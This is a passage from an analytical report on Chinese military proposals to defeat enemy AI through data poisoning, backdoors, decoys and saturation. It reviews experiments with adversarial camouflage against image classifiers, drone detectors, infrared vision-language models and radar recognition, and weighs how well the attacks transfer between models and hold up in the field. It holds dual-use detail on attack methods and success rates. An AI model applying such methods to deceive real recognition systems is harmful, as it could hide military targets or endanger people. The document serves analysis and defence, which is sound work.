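Engineers can prevent the delay by having the program discard whatever it can't process, but it may then discard real targets. If it keeps 100 of the 550 detections and can't tell real from false, it will keep about nine of the 50 real ones. If it can rank them well, it may keep nearly all 50. How well saturation works therefore depends on the quality of the false targets as well as their number. Burdette and his co-authors emphasise numbers. They expect large swarms of autonomous decoys to create a fog of false information, and think the scale of each side's sensors and deception will matter more than which side's sensors are more advanced.

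Computer scientists usually call this kind of overload a denial-of-service attack. In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a subtler version aimed at AI, which uses "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. An attacker needs only a few of them but has to tailor them to the model. According to Defense One, PLA authors propose flooding the enemy with signals, which doesn't require knowledge of the model.

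### The 2024 list of soft kills

Defense One also mentions a 2024 study in which PLA researchers list data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as soft kills against AI. It does not name the study or its authors. Tong and Huang published their article on attack and defence in intelligentized warfare the same year, but its abstract contains no such list, and there is no good reason to treat the two as the same work.

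The meaning of "reversal" is unclear. It may translate 逆向, which Chinese security researchers use for model inversion, or inferring what a model's training data contained from its outputs. This would be espionage that could tell an attacker which vehicles the enemy's model had learned to recognise, but it wouldn't disable anything. "Reversal" may instead translate 翻转 ("flipping"), the usual Chinese word for swapping the labels on training examples, which is a form of data poisoning.

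An attacker would do better to flip labels in one direction than at random. In a set of ten lorries with a heat of 0.2 and ten tanks at 0.8, the line halfway between the two averages is at 0.5. Swapping the labels of two of each raises the average for "lorry" to 0.32 and lowers the average for "tank" to 0.68, but the line stays at 0.5. If the attacker instead relabels three tanks as lorries and changes nothing else, the line moves to about 0.57, and a tank at 0.55 now passes as a lorry.

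The list is closer to the research literature than the PLA Daily scheme is. Every item on it exploits how a model learns or responds to inputs, and it leaves out camouflage and jamming. Its attacks also depend more on preparation. A backdoor, for example, has to be in place before the enemy starts using the model, perhaps years before a war.

### How much of this is new?

The proposals that match a research term closely are in the minority.

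| Proposal | Nearest research term | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training samples | Data poisoning | Close |
| Backdoor insertion | Backdoor | Close |
| Crafted inputs | Adversarial example | Close |
| Corrupted reward signals | Reward poisoning | Close in training, doubtful in battle |
| Testing the enemy's algorithms | Query attack | Partial: few tests, little information from each |
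| Unexpected manoeuvre | Distribution shift | Loose: mostly ordinary surprise |
| Altered vehicle signatures | Physical attack | Loose: usually camouflage or a decoy |
| Junk data in the live feed | None | Ordinary deception |
| Saturation with signals | Denial of service | Loose: mostly jamming and false targets |
| Strikes on data centres and links | None | Bombing and hacking |

The proposed attacks can be sorted by whether they would still work if the enemy replaced its AI with trained people. A missile would still destroy the building, jamming would still block the radio link, and a good decoy would still attract fire. Data poisoning would fail because there would be no model to corrupt. Scrambling the signals that guide a drone swarm, which Defense One reports as a way to defeat algorithms, would work just as well on drones that people steer by radio.

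Most of the products that Defense One describes as support for the counter-data approach belong to the older group. Yangzhou Spark sells camouflage nets, smoke generators and radar reflectors, and JX Gauss sells inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. An army could have used all of them against human observers. PLA writers on drones acknowledge this continuity more openly. The July 2021 PLA Daily article on counter-unmanned operations describes a mixed "toolset" of high and low technology that includes traditional air defences.

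Older methods such as decoys may well be more effective than adversarial examples, but they require different defences. Zhang, Shi and colleagues review defences against adversarial examples, including one that adds a layer of random noise inside the neural network. That might help against a pattern computed to exploit the model, but it would do little against an inflatable launcher that looks like a real one. To identify the decoy, the defender needs another sensor or a closer look.

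### Why attack all three at once?

According to Defense One, PLA Daily argued that attacking data, algorithms and computing power together is the most reliable way to "break intelligence". Defense One doesn't report the reasons, but the obvious one is that the parts depend on each other, so disabling any one of them brings down the rest. Shane Shaneman made this point about the American AI stack.

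This dependence only partly supports the conclusion. Suppose each attack has an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling its target. Attacking all three parts then has about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of disabling at least one, but takes three times the effort of attacking one. If the attacker instead divides the original effort equally and each attack's chance falls to 10 per cent, the chance of disabling at least one part is about 27 per cent, slightly worse than concentrating on one. Dividing the effort is better only when additional effort against the same part brings diminishing returns. For example, if each attack still had a 20 per cent chance with a third of the effort, the chance of disabling at least one part would be about 49 per cent.

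A better argument for attacking the data, the model and the computing power together is that it makes recovery harder by depriving the enemy of what it needs for repairs. An army that finds a weakness in its model will want to retrain it, which takes clean data and spare computing power. An army that suspects false data will want to compare several sensors, which also takes computing power. This argument applies mainly to a long campaign, because an army would not retrain a model during an air raid.

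The attacks can also interfere with each other. Deception works only if the enemy's system is running and the enemy believes it. If jamming has cut the link to a model, false data sent over that link can't mislead it. Noise from another unit's transmissions may drown out a carefully computed pattern. A commander whose data centre has exploded, or whose screen has filled with impossible targets, is likely to stop trusting the AI and turn to other sources. Defense One describes the purpose of the approach as making the enemy's AI chase phantoms and miss the real threat. That requires leaving the computers intact, at least until the deception has worked. Attacking all three parts makes more sense if the aim is to leave the enemy without AI.

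The PLA would also have to coordinate the attacks. Poisoning happens months or years before a battle, units in the field handle camouflage, and missile forces or cyber units would strike the data centres. According to Morris and colleagues, other PLA Daily articles from the same month describe incompatible hardware and software, data that units can't share, and commanders who don't understand data well. Those problems would make it hard to time a deception, a jamming operation and a missile strike to support one another.

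## What have Chinese defence laboratories shown they can deceive?

Chinese defence laboratories have deceived image classifiers in simulation, on a turntable and in short-range tests with a thermal camera. They have also tried printed panels against software that searches drone footage for vehicles. Four experimental papers and one review, dated 2023 to 2026, illustrate this work. Each has at least one author at a military academy, a military research institute or a rocket maker. These papers cover only a small part of what PLA authors propose. All four experiments use adversarial examples, and none involves poisoned training data, false rewards or an attack on computing power.

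### Classifying a picture of one vehicle

Duan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers*, computed a pattern that covers a whole vehicle and makes a classifier give it a particular wrong label. Six of the eight authors belong to two army academies, the Army Military Transportation University and the Army Engineering University. The team tried to get a jeep labelled "tractor" or "traffic light". Getting just any wrong label would have proved little, because their classifiers distinguish many kinds of car and easily mistake one for another.

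They developed the pattern on four public classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the tests they built a city in a game engine and rendered the jeep from 120 viewpoints, in bright and in dim light. The classifiers recognised the unpainted jeep every time. With the pattern, the share of pictures that got the label the researchers wanted was, in per cent:

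| Classifier | "Tractor", bright | "Tractor", dim | "Traffic light", bright | "Traffic light", dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (used to develop the pattern) | 89.2 | 75.0 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 71.7 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Xception-71 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 58.3 |
| NASNet | 86.7 | 76.7 | 30.0 | 39.2 |

The pattern transferred well to NASNet and much less reliably to DenseNet. The choice of wrong label mattered at least as much as the model. Duan and colleagues think "tractor" was easier because jeeps and tractors both have prominent wheels. That resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since covering the jeep with ordinary pictures of a tractor worked at most 5.8 per cent of the time.

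The researchers then 3D-printed a model of the jeep with the "tractor" pattern, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. The success rate ranged from 58 to 72 per cent across five videos. Their counts add up to 1,410 successes in 2,122 frames, or about 66 per cent. This is the paper's main physical-world result, and it shows that the pattern still works when printed and filmed with a real camera in changing light. But they scored the videos with Inception-v3, one of the four classifiers on which they had developed the pattern. This was therefore a white-box test, and it does not show how well the pattern would work against a model the attacker has never seen.

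In a separate black-box test, Duan and colleagues sent 100 pictures of the patterned vehicle, apparently from the simulator, to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose internals they couldn't inspect. Clarifai labelled 42 of them "tractor" with high confidence. This result is hard to compare with the others because Clarifai scores each label separately, so a picture can score highly as both a tractor and a car. The researchers also don't report how often the service labelled an unpainted jeep a tractor.

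Yang and colleagues, at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, wanted a classifier to label 20 kinds of target, including early-warning aircraft, amphibious assault ships and main battle tanks, all as civilian vehicles. Their pictures came from a national "algorithm confrontation" contest that the National University of Defense Technology co-organised.

The strongest attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 95.7 per cent to 6.0 per cent. Making it choose a particular wrong label was much harder. The paper's text gives the share of targets mislabelled as civilian vehicles as 38.2 per cent, but its formula and results table give 42.5 per cent. Any wrong label might be enough for an army that only wants its tanks overlooked, but trying to pass them off as civilian traffic would have failed more often than it succeeded.

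This result relied on large changes to the picture. The patch could cover up to 60 per cent of it and change each pixel by up to 60 of the usual 256 brightness levels. When Yang and colleagues reduced these limits to 10 per cent and 10 levels, accuracy still fell to 48.1 per cent, but the classifier mistook almost no targets for civilian vehicles. The classifier combined two networks, and 48.1 is almost exactly half of 95.7. The patch may therefore have defeated the network it was built on and left the other unaffected, meaning that it barely transferred, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't break the figure down.

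All of this was done on image files. Yang and colleagues added the patch to the pixels of the original picture, so the tank still shows through it. They didn't make a printed panel, which would hide whatever was behind it.

### Finding a vehicle in a larger scene

Unlike a classifier, a detector has to search a whole scene and draw a box around each object before labelling it, which is closer to what a reconnaissance drone needs. A pattern that fools a classifier may not fool a detector, because the detector checks many overlapping regions and may find the object in one that the pattern hardly affects.

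Yang and colleagues ran a small test of this on YOLOv5, a widely used detector, using overhead pictures of ships. Their patches covered less than 2 per cent of the box around each ship, and were far smaller than those in the classification test. Precision, the share of reported ships that were real, fell from 52.2 to 26.9 per cent. Recall, the share of real ships that the detector found, fell from 33.7 to 16.2 per cent. However, the detector missed two thirds of the ships even without the patches. No navy would rely on a detector that poor, and a better one might have been harder to fool.

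*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with real drones. Three of its four authors give the Academy of Military Sciences as their institution, and the fourth is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They targeted detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. They took four public designs (three versions of YOLO, and Faster R-CNN) and trained them further on drone pictures of vehicles. All four then scored above 90 per cent in average precision on a standard set of such pictures, so they were working well, unlike the ship detector.

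In outdoor tests, Long and colleagues placed printed panels 1.2 metres wide on vehicle roofs, covering less than a third of each vehicle's surface, and filmed the vehicles with two models of commercial drone. They report that one pattern worked across different distances, viewing angles and scenes, and that it outperformed earlier attacks on image files. They measure success as the share of detections that disappear.

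A second sensor is the usual check on a deception, but this panel affects both cameras at once, because colours absorb different amounts of sunlight and so reach different temperatures. Long and colleagues describe the effect with the equation

T = (αG/εσ + T₀⁴)^¼

where T is the surface temperature, T₀ the temperature of the surroundings, G the strength of the sunlight and α the share of it that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. The other two terms are the material's emissivity, ε, and a physical constant, σ. Long and colleagues note that there is some sunlight on cloudy days too. At night, though, G is zero, the first term vanishes and every colour ends up at the temperature of its surroundings. The infrared half of the pattern should therefore fade after dark, which is when an army depends most on infrared cameras.

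### Models that describe what they see

In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted vision-language models to infrared images and then attacked them. Military users may soon want such models, which can describe a scene in sentences or answer questions about it. The lead authors work at a civilian university in Xinjiang. Three of the eleven authors belong to the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences, and two of those three, Jiang Tingsong and Yao Wen, also co-wrote the drone paper.

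Hu and colleagues designed patterns that show up in infrared for a person to wear. They used a single pattern per model instead of computing a new one for each picture, because the wearer can't change clothes between video frames. In tests on image files, the share of people whom the model labelled as something else depended heavily on its visual encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The share was 94.3 per cent for OpenAI's encoder, 61.7 for OpenCLIP, 48.0 for EVA-CLIP and 34.3 for Meta-CLIP. Three older infrared patterns achieved between about 18 and 34 per cent, so on Meta-CLIP the new one was only a moderate improvement.

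The effect on sentences was smaller. The researchers had GPT-5 grade the answers. For LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, the share of correct answers fell from 68 to 51 per cent, and the score for its descriptions fell from 66 to 49 out of 100.

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues filmed a person with a thermal camera at distances of 6 to 13 metres. The model misclassified the person in 70.8 per cent of frames indoors and 74.0 per cent outdoors. The model was probably OpenAI's encoder, the most vulnerable of the four, since the paper names it as the default for such tests. They sampled three frames a second from each 80- to 90-second video, which gives about 250 closely related frames per scene.

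A success rate averaged over all frames also doesn't show how long the deception lasted without a break. If each frame were an independent trial, a pattern that worked 74 per cent of the time would fool the model in ten consecutive frames only about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰). The true figure is probably higher, because a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next.

Hu and colleagues could not see the model's parameters, but they could read the encoder's internal representation of each picture, which an enemy's system would not normally reveal, so this was also not a black-box attack. When they moved a pattern built on OpenAI's encoder to the other three, it succeeded 14.5, 51.2 and 14.0 per cent of the time. The paper gives an average of 43.5 per cent for this experiment, but that includes the 94.3 per cent on the original encoder, and the average for the other three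 is 26.5 per cent.

Some of the mistakes would have exposed the deception. In the examples that Hu and colleagues print, OpenAI's encoder labels people as zebras, giraffes and an elephant. If it gave one of these labels to a person approaching an airbase, an analyst would look at the picture and see the error.

### Radar images

Armies depend on radar where cameras fail, because it works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a picture of the ground. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by five researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, reviews attacks on programs that recognise targets in such pictures, and defences against those attacks. It opens with a radar image of a self-propelled howitzer that a network labels "bulldozer"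 after the image is slightly altered.

The review tabulates 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images. Nine considered only white-box attacks, and 13 used MSTAR, an American image set from the 1990s. High success rates on MSTAR may therefore reflect that set more than radar in general. Gao and colleagues recognise that in war neither side knows the other's model or receives feedback from it. They also report that black-box attacks take a long time to compute and usually succeed less often than white-box ones.

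An altered radar image is harder to turn into a physical attack than an altered photograph. Paint can directly change how a pixel looks in a photograph, but the brightness of a point in a radar image comes from the combined energy of many echoes, so an attacker has to change how the target reflects radar waves. Early studies ignored this and altered the image pixel by pixel. Later studies allowed only changes that look like reflections from simple metal shapes, but still used single images of stationary targets. Gao and colleagues consider the later approach more realistic, but conclude that adversarial examples for radar lack a reliable physical form and remain far from practical use.

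This was apparently still true two years later. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on simulated attacks of this kind, says that nobody had physically demonstrated one against a SAR recognition system, even though researchers commonly call their simulations "physical" attacks.

Gao and colleagues find problems with the defences too. Cleaning suspicious changes out of the input also makes the program worse at recognising unaltered targets. Training on adversarial examples takes a long time, and an attacker can compute new ones against the improved model. A detector of adversarial inputs can warn the operator, but it can't say what the target really is. The review ends with five open problems:

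1. Attacks on one-dimensional radar profiles. These record only how strongly a target reflects at each distance from the radar, and they change as an aircraft turns. An attack has to allow for the turning, and in 2023 nobody had published a defence.
2. Recognition from few examples. An army seldom has many radar images of enemy equipment, so it may start from a model that someone else trained, which could contain a backdoor. Gao and colleagues knew of no public study of backdoors in radar-image recognition.
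3. Attacks on detectors. Radar systems often find and identify targets in one process, so fooling a classifier alone is not enough.
4. Telling an attack from a new kind of target. Both look abnormal to the program, but its owner would want to learn from the new target and discard the attack.
5. Physical form. Researchers need to connect changes in the image with the way real objects reflect radar, and to find changes that work against radars of different resolutions.

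The second and fourth problems are mainly the defender's, while the third and fifth are mainly the attacker's.

### Attack, defence or both?

The introductions give different reasons for similar work.

| Paper | Reason given in the introduction | Attack or defence? | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Users of radar recognition must consider how to design adversarial examples and how to stop them | Both | None (a review) |
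| Duan and colleagues | Physical adversarial examples threaten deployed systems such as driverless cars | Attack, presented as security research | Printed model on a turntable |
| Yang and colleagues | Hiding high-value targets from intelligent reconnaissance is urgent | Attack on the enemy's model to protect one's own forces | Altered image files |
| Long and colleagues | Developers need to understand the weaknesses of detectors used in surveillance and rescue | Attack, as a test of robustness | Vehicles filmed from drones |
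| Hu and colleagues | Nobody had examined how infrared language models cope with a physical pattern | Attack, as a test of robustness | Person in front of a thermal camera |

Only Yang and colleagues say their main aim is to deceive an enemy, though they also added 1,200 adversarial images to their training data to strengthen the classifier. Duan and colleagues write in their conclusion that their work could make recognition systems more secure and help people protect their privacy from such systems, but they don't test a defence. Attack and defence overlap in military use, since a patch that keeps a missile away from a tank protects the tank by attacking the missile's software.

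Readership may explain part of the difference. Yang's team published in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*, whose readers need no civilian justification. Long's and Hu's teams wrote in English for computer scientists, who expect a paper on attacks to explain how it will improve robustness. But Duan's team also published in Chinese and wrote about driverless cars, and five papers are too few to establish a pattern.

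The civilian reasons given for this work are usually true, because a developer can't measure a weakness without exploiting it. Researchers without any military connection justify attacks in the same way. The work also has offensive uses, since the roof panel that tests a Chinese detector could be fitted to a Chinese lorry to deceive an enemy's. This military purpose isn't unique to China. Yang and colleagues cite European work from 2019 and 2020 on adversarial camouflage for warships and against detection from the air.

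### What nobody has shown in public

The four experiments attacked public research models, versions of those models that the researchers had trained further, and one commercial service. None attacked a foreign army's model. The researchers also chose the test conditions. Only Long and colleagues combined real vehicles, drones and detectors, and their detectors were public designs that anyone can study. Chen simulated a battle but did not test against a real sensor.

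The black-box evidence is especially thin. It consists of Duan and colleagues' simulated pictures, including those they sent to Clarifai, and Hu and colleagues' measurements of transfer between encoders. In both papers the results varied widely between models, so an army that didn't know which model its enemy used could hardly use them to predict whether a pattern would work.

Secrecy limits what anyone can infer from these gaps. Researchers tend to publish their successes, which makes the open record look too favourable to the attacker. But an army has reason to keep its best results secret. If a Chinese laboratory had a pattern that defeated the software on a particular American drone, publishing it would invite the Americans to retrain the model.

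## Would these attacks work in a real operation?

Attacks on enemy AI can work at short range against a model the attacker knows well, but no public test shows that an army could rely on them against a system it has never seen. Chen's 2022 paper makes the most ambitious Chinese case for their value in battle. It simulates an air attack that fails because the attacking force's AI can't recognise its target.

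### Chen's simulated air attack

Chen treats the length of a kill chain as the sum of the time its steps take:

T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

Unless someone has hacked the computers, an adversarial example can enter the system only when a sensor observes the target. In the "find" step, it may stop the software from nominating the object as a potential target. In the "fix" step, it disrupts classification and identification, and Chen argues that the time this step takes, T(fix), could then go to infinity, so the kill chain would never be completed. The "track" step uses little AI and takes no longer than before, but it passes the false data on to the "target" step, where software ranks targets, chooses when to strike and estimates collateral damage. In the "assess" step, the software may misjudge whether the strike succeeded. In Chen's final formula,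 four of the six steps take longer, while "track" and "engage" are unchanged.

Adding up the time each step takes is a sensible way to count delay, but treating one step's time as infinite assumes that nobody can do that step without AI. If software identifies a target in one second and an analyst needs ten minutes, a successful attack on the software adds about ten minutes. The army then works at the speed it had before it used AI.

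Chen ran the simulation in a commercial wargame, Command: Modern Operations. The blue side sends an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone to find a target at the red side's airfield and F-35 fighters to bomb it. The red side defends with surface-based air defences and F-22 fighters. In the first run, Chen set the coefficient for the drone's ability to detect and identify the target to 1, which represents full ability. In the second, Chen gave it a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 to represent adversarial textures or spotlights on the target.

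| Measure | Without adversarial examples | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Mission time | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |

In the second run, the drone's software doesn't recognise the building as a target. Blue's commander knows from other intelligence that there is a target in the area, so he or she keeps sending the drone closer. The drone identifies the target from about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) away, but red's air defences shoot the drone down and blue gives up the attack. The two mission times measure different things, because blue succeeded in the six-minute run and failed in the 31-minute one.

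Neither run used a neural network. Chen lowered the coefficient by hand, so the result shows how poor detection hurts an attacker, but not that adversarial examples cause poor detection. Fog, smoke or an ordinary camouflage net would justify the same change. A coefficient of 0.1 also means something very different from one of 0.9, but the paper gives only one figure for each measure and no spread.

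The scenario also favors the deceiver. An airfield doesn't move, and a real attacker would probably have its coordinates before the drone took off. Blue has reconnaissance satellites, but Chen doesn't describe Blue using them in the second run.

Chen hardly discusses such limits. The abstract lists the technology's current challenges among the paper's topics, but the paper has no section on limitations, and Chen claims in the conclusion that the simulation verified the "lethal impact" of adversarial examples. Chen notes that the simulation covers only the "find" and "fix" steps but presents this as a strength, since interfering with two steps was enough to defeat the mission. The paper's most plausible prediction is that the risk of such attacks will slow the military adoption of AI, which could happen even if the attacks rarely worked.

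### RAND's experiments

In the same year, RAND published a much less favourable assessment by Zhang and colleagues, who tested real models. They imagined American forces looking for one valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications, while the enemy tried to hide it. They left out decoys, which are a large part of what PLA authors propose.

The researchers' first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know about the target model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and it classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it at five levels of attacker knowledge, building a substitute model whenever the attacker had no access to the real one.

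| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8 |
| Training data and network design | 10 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

Secrecy barely protected the network, which supports Chen's side of the argument. But the attacker could alter every pixel, and attacker and defender used pictures from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues suspected that sharing a collection made the attacker's substitute network unusually similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. A real army would have to collect and label its own pictures, so building a substitute would account for much of the extra work of attacking an unknown network.

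They also tried a defence in which the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data and replaces the one in use if an enemy steals it. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 per cent under the black-box attack, worse than the 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it.

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors. In image files, the patches cut detection almost to zero. The researchers then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep outdoors and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). At 100 feet, the patches made the detectors mark the Jeep as two objects. Much above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. A surveillance aircraft might be 250 kilometres away, and the researchers thought patches would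 have to be at least as big as football fields to work at such distances.

They added that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the detector would see the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average (1 ÷ (30 × 0.01)). Because neighbouring frames aren't independent, the patch's failures would come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

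The field test was also a poor test of the detectors. None had a category for Jeeps, two had been trained on images of towns and suburbs rather than desert, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. The football-field estimate depends on the camera too, because a lens that shows a distant vehicle more clearly does the same for the pattern on its roof.

Simple interference sometimes did more damage than adversarial examples. A speaker-recognition program identified 82 per cent of Chinese voice clips correctly. Adversarial noise reduced this to 70 per cent, plain static to 56, and a lower sampling rate to 32. The comparison is a little unfair, since the adversarial noise was meant to fool a program that transcribes speech, not one that recognises speakers. But there are similarly simple methods for disguising vehicles. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real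 Risks*, suggest that an army facing a model trained on tanks in desert colours could repaint its tanks in woodland colours. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) notes that foliage and netting hide the cues a detector needs to tell similar military vehicles apart, even when the vehicles are clearly visible.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected other researchers of picking their best examples.

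### Distance, angle and weather

A later paper, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), explains why the Jeep patches faded by calculating how much of a printed pattern survives when a drone photographs it. The decal is 2 metres wide and 256 dots across. If each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, about seven dots fit across one pixel (256 × 0.056 ÷ 2). The camera averages them, so only coarse blocks of colour reach the model.

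They tested such decals on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial pictures, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres and at angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off vertical. For comparison, they put an ordinary design of the same size on the same roofs. With the adversarial decal, the detector RetinaNet missed 5.3 per cent of the vehicles it had previously found, even though the researchers had full access to it. With the ordinary design, it missed 3.4 per cent. Across four detectors, the adversarial decal's effect exceeded the ordinary design's by at most 2.6 percentage points.

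The results for segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were less reassuring for a defender. DeepLabv3, one such model, failed on 77 per cent of vehicles with the adversarial decal and 17 per cent with the ordinary one. The researchers had not used DeepLabv3 to design the decal, and the segmentation model they had used failed on only 13 per cent. An unknown model may therefore be more vulnerable than the one the attacker studied.

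One decal also had to work on every vehicle and from every height and angle. To measure how much this weakened the attack, Shrestha and colleagues took 24 overhead views and computed a separate pattern for each, within the same limits on colour and design. All 24 worked, while the single decal worked in 10 of the 24 views. The lower figure is the relevant one, because an army can't change the pattern on a vehicle each time the drone moves.

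They then stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and had no successes. They calculated that the true success rate was unlikely to be above 13.3 per cent. If they used the customary 95 per cent confidence level, they ran only 21 trials (1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133). The success rate in simulation had been 12.1 per cent, which is below that limit, so the test was too small to show that the decals don't work.

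The attack's effect also depends on where the pattern is placed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, an older detector to which they had full access. In edited pictures, strips on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, and a patch on the roof cut it by 73 per cent. The roof patch worked better in the outdoor results, which Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. From a height of about 40 metres, it cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 25 or 57 per cent for the strips. A roof patch also moves with the car, while strips have to lie in the right position beside it.

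Much of a patch's apparent adversarial effect can come simply from covering part of the target. In Woo and Lee's edited pictures, the roof patch reduced the detector's average precision from 56 to 6 per cent, while a random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20 per cent. So 36 of the 50 points lost to the roof patch didn't depend on an adversarial design, although Woo and Lee attribute the detector's loss of precision mainly to the optimised patterns.

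They also report that training a patch for fog, rain and snow made it weaker. The weather-trained roof patch cut confidence by 54 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without that training. But it lowered average precision slightly further, to 4 per cent instead of 6, so whether it was weaker depends on the measure. The researchers simulated the weather by computer.

Some recent physical tests favour the attacker. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a printed patch on the target cut the confidence of an undefended aerial detector to 0.01, nearly as low as the digital version did. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims that its patches had high success rates after being printed and photographed, and against different detectors. Those detectors are designed for cars, which see objects at much shorter range than a surveillance aircraft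 does.

An army would also want a pattern that it can manufacture and that doesn't attract attention. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) says that many existing patterns are conspicuous or use colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles. *VFACamou* (2026) proposes clothing that blends into its surroundings and still works as a drone's height and viewpoint change, and reports that it greatly reduces detection by several detectors. If others confirm that result, one of the main practical objections will be weaker, at least for soldiers on foot.

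### Unknown models and software updates

An attacker who doesn't have the enemy's model has to build the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built attacks on one public network, ResNet-50, and tried them on others. A basic attack that repeats many small steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6 per cent of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 7.5 per cent of the time. A better method, GRA, raised the second figure to 46.3 per cent and averaged about 65 per cent across twelve other models and defences. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the difference between models. However, the tests used edited image files and didn't include the effects of printing, distance or weather.

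Published figures may understate how well attacks transfer between models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that researchers normally build their attacks on an undefended substitute model. When the attacker could choose a defended substitute instead, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10, an increase of 12.6 percentage points, and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet, an increase of 4.2 points.

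*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that computed vehicle camouflage reduced the average precision of detectors that had not been used to design it by at least 47.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers between detectors in digital tests. The physical test was far from battlefield conditions, since the researchers projected the camouflage onto scale models and photographed them with a phone.

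An update makes a known model partly unknown to the attacker, but it may not stop the attack from working. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers built a patch on one self-driving model and used it against a second model with a different internal design, both before and after further training. The patch scored 100 per cent on one of two measures of success, and on the other it did about as well as when the attacker knew the target model's parameters. The two models used the same type of visual network, which probably helped. Many military developers may likewise start from a public network, and an update that keeps that network and adds some training data could leave the weakness in place.

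An update aimed at the attack itself is more effective. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which reduced a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector on images that included the reflectors brought its precision back to 56 per cent. In the *ARMOR* test, a detector trained to resist patches kept a confidence of 0.75, while the undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01.

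Zhang and colleagues think an adversarial attack can be used only once if the enemy discovers it. They estimate that an army would need days or weeks to develop a fix and could then install it within hours. Discovery takes longer, however, because no alarm goes off when the software misses a vehicle. A pattern saved for the first day of a war could work until someone noticed, which favours a short surprise attack over a long campaign.

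### Several sensors

Zhang and colleagues expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks, because a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors' reports. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect a vehicle 80 per cent of the time, independently, and an attack cuts the camera's rate to 10 per cent. If the system requires detections from two of the three, its detection rate falls from about 90 to 67 per cent. If it accepts a detection from any one, the rate falls only from about 99 to 96 per cent, but the system will raise more false alarms and could be easier to fool with decoys.

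A badly designed combination of sensors can fail without any attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes. A patch that makes a vehicle's label change repeatedly would do less harm to such a system.

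Writers in 2022 could describe adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor. That is no longer true, because the roof panels that Long and colleagues tested in 2025 affected an ordinary camera and an infrared one together. But the panels work through colour, which has no comparable effect on a radar echo or a radio transmission. An army that wanted to deceive all of these sensors would need a separate measure for each and would have to make the false signals agree.

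### No feedback

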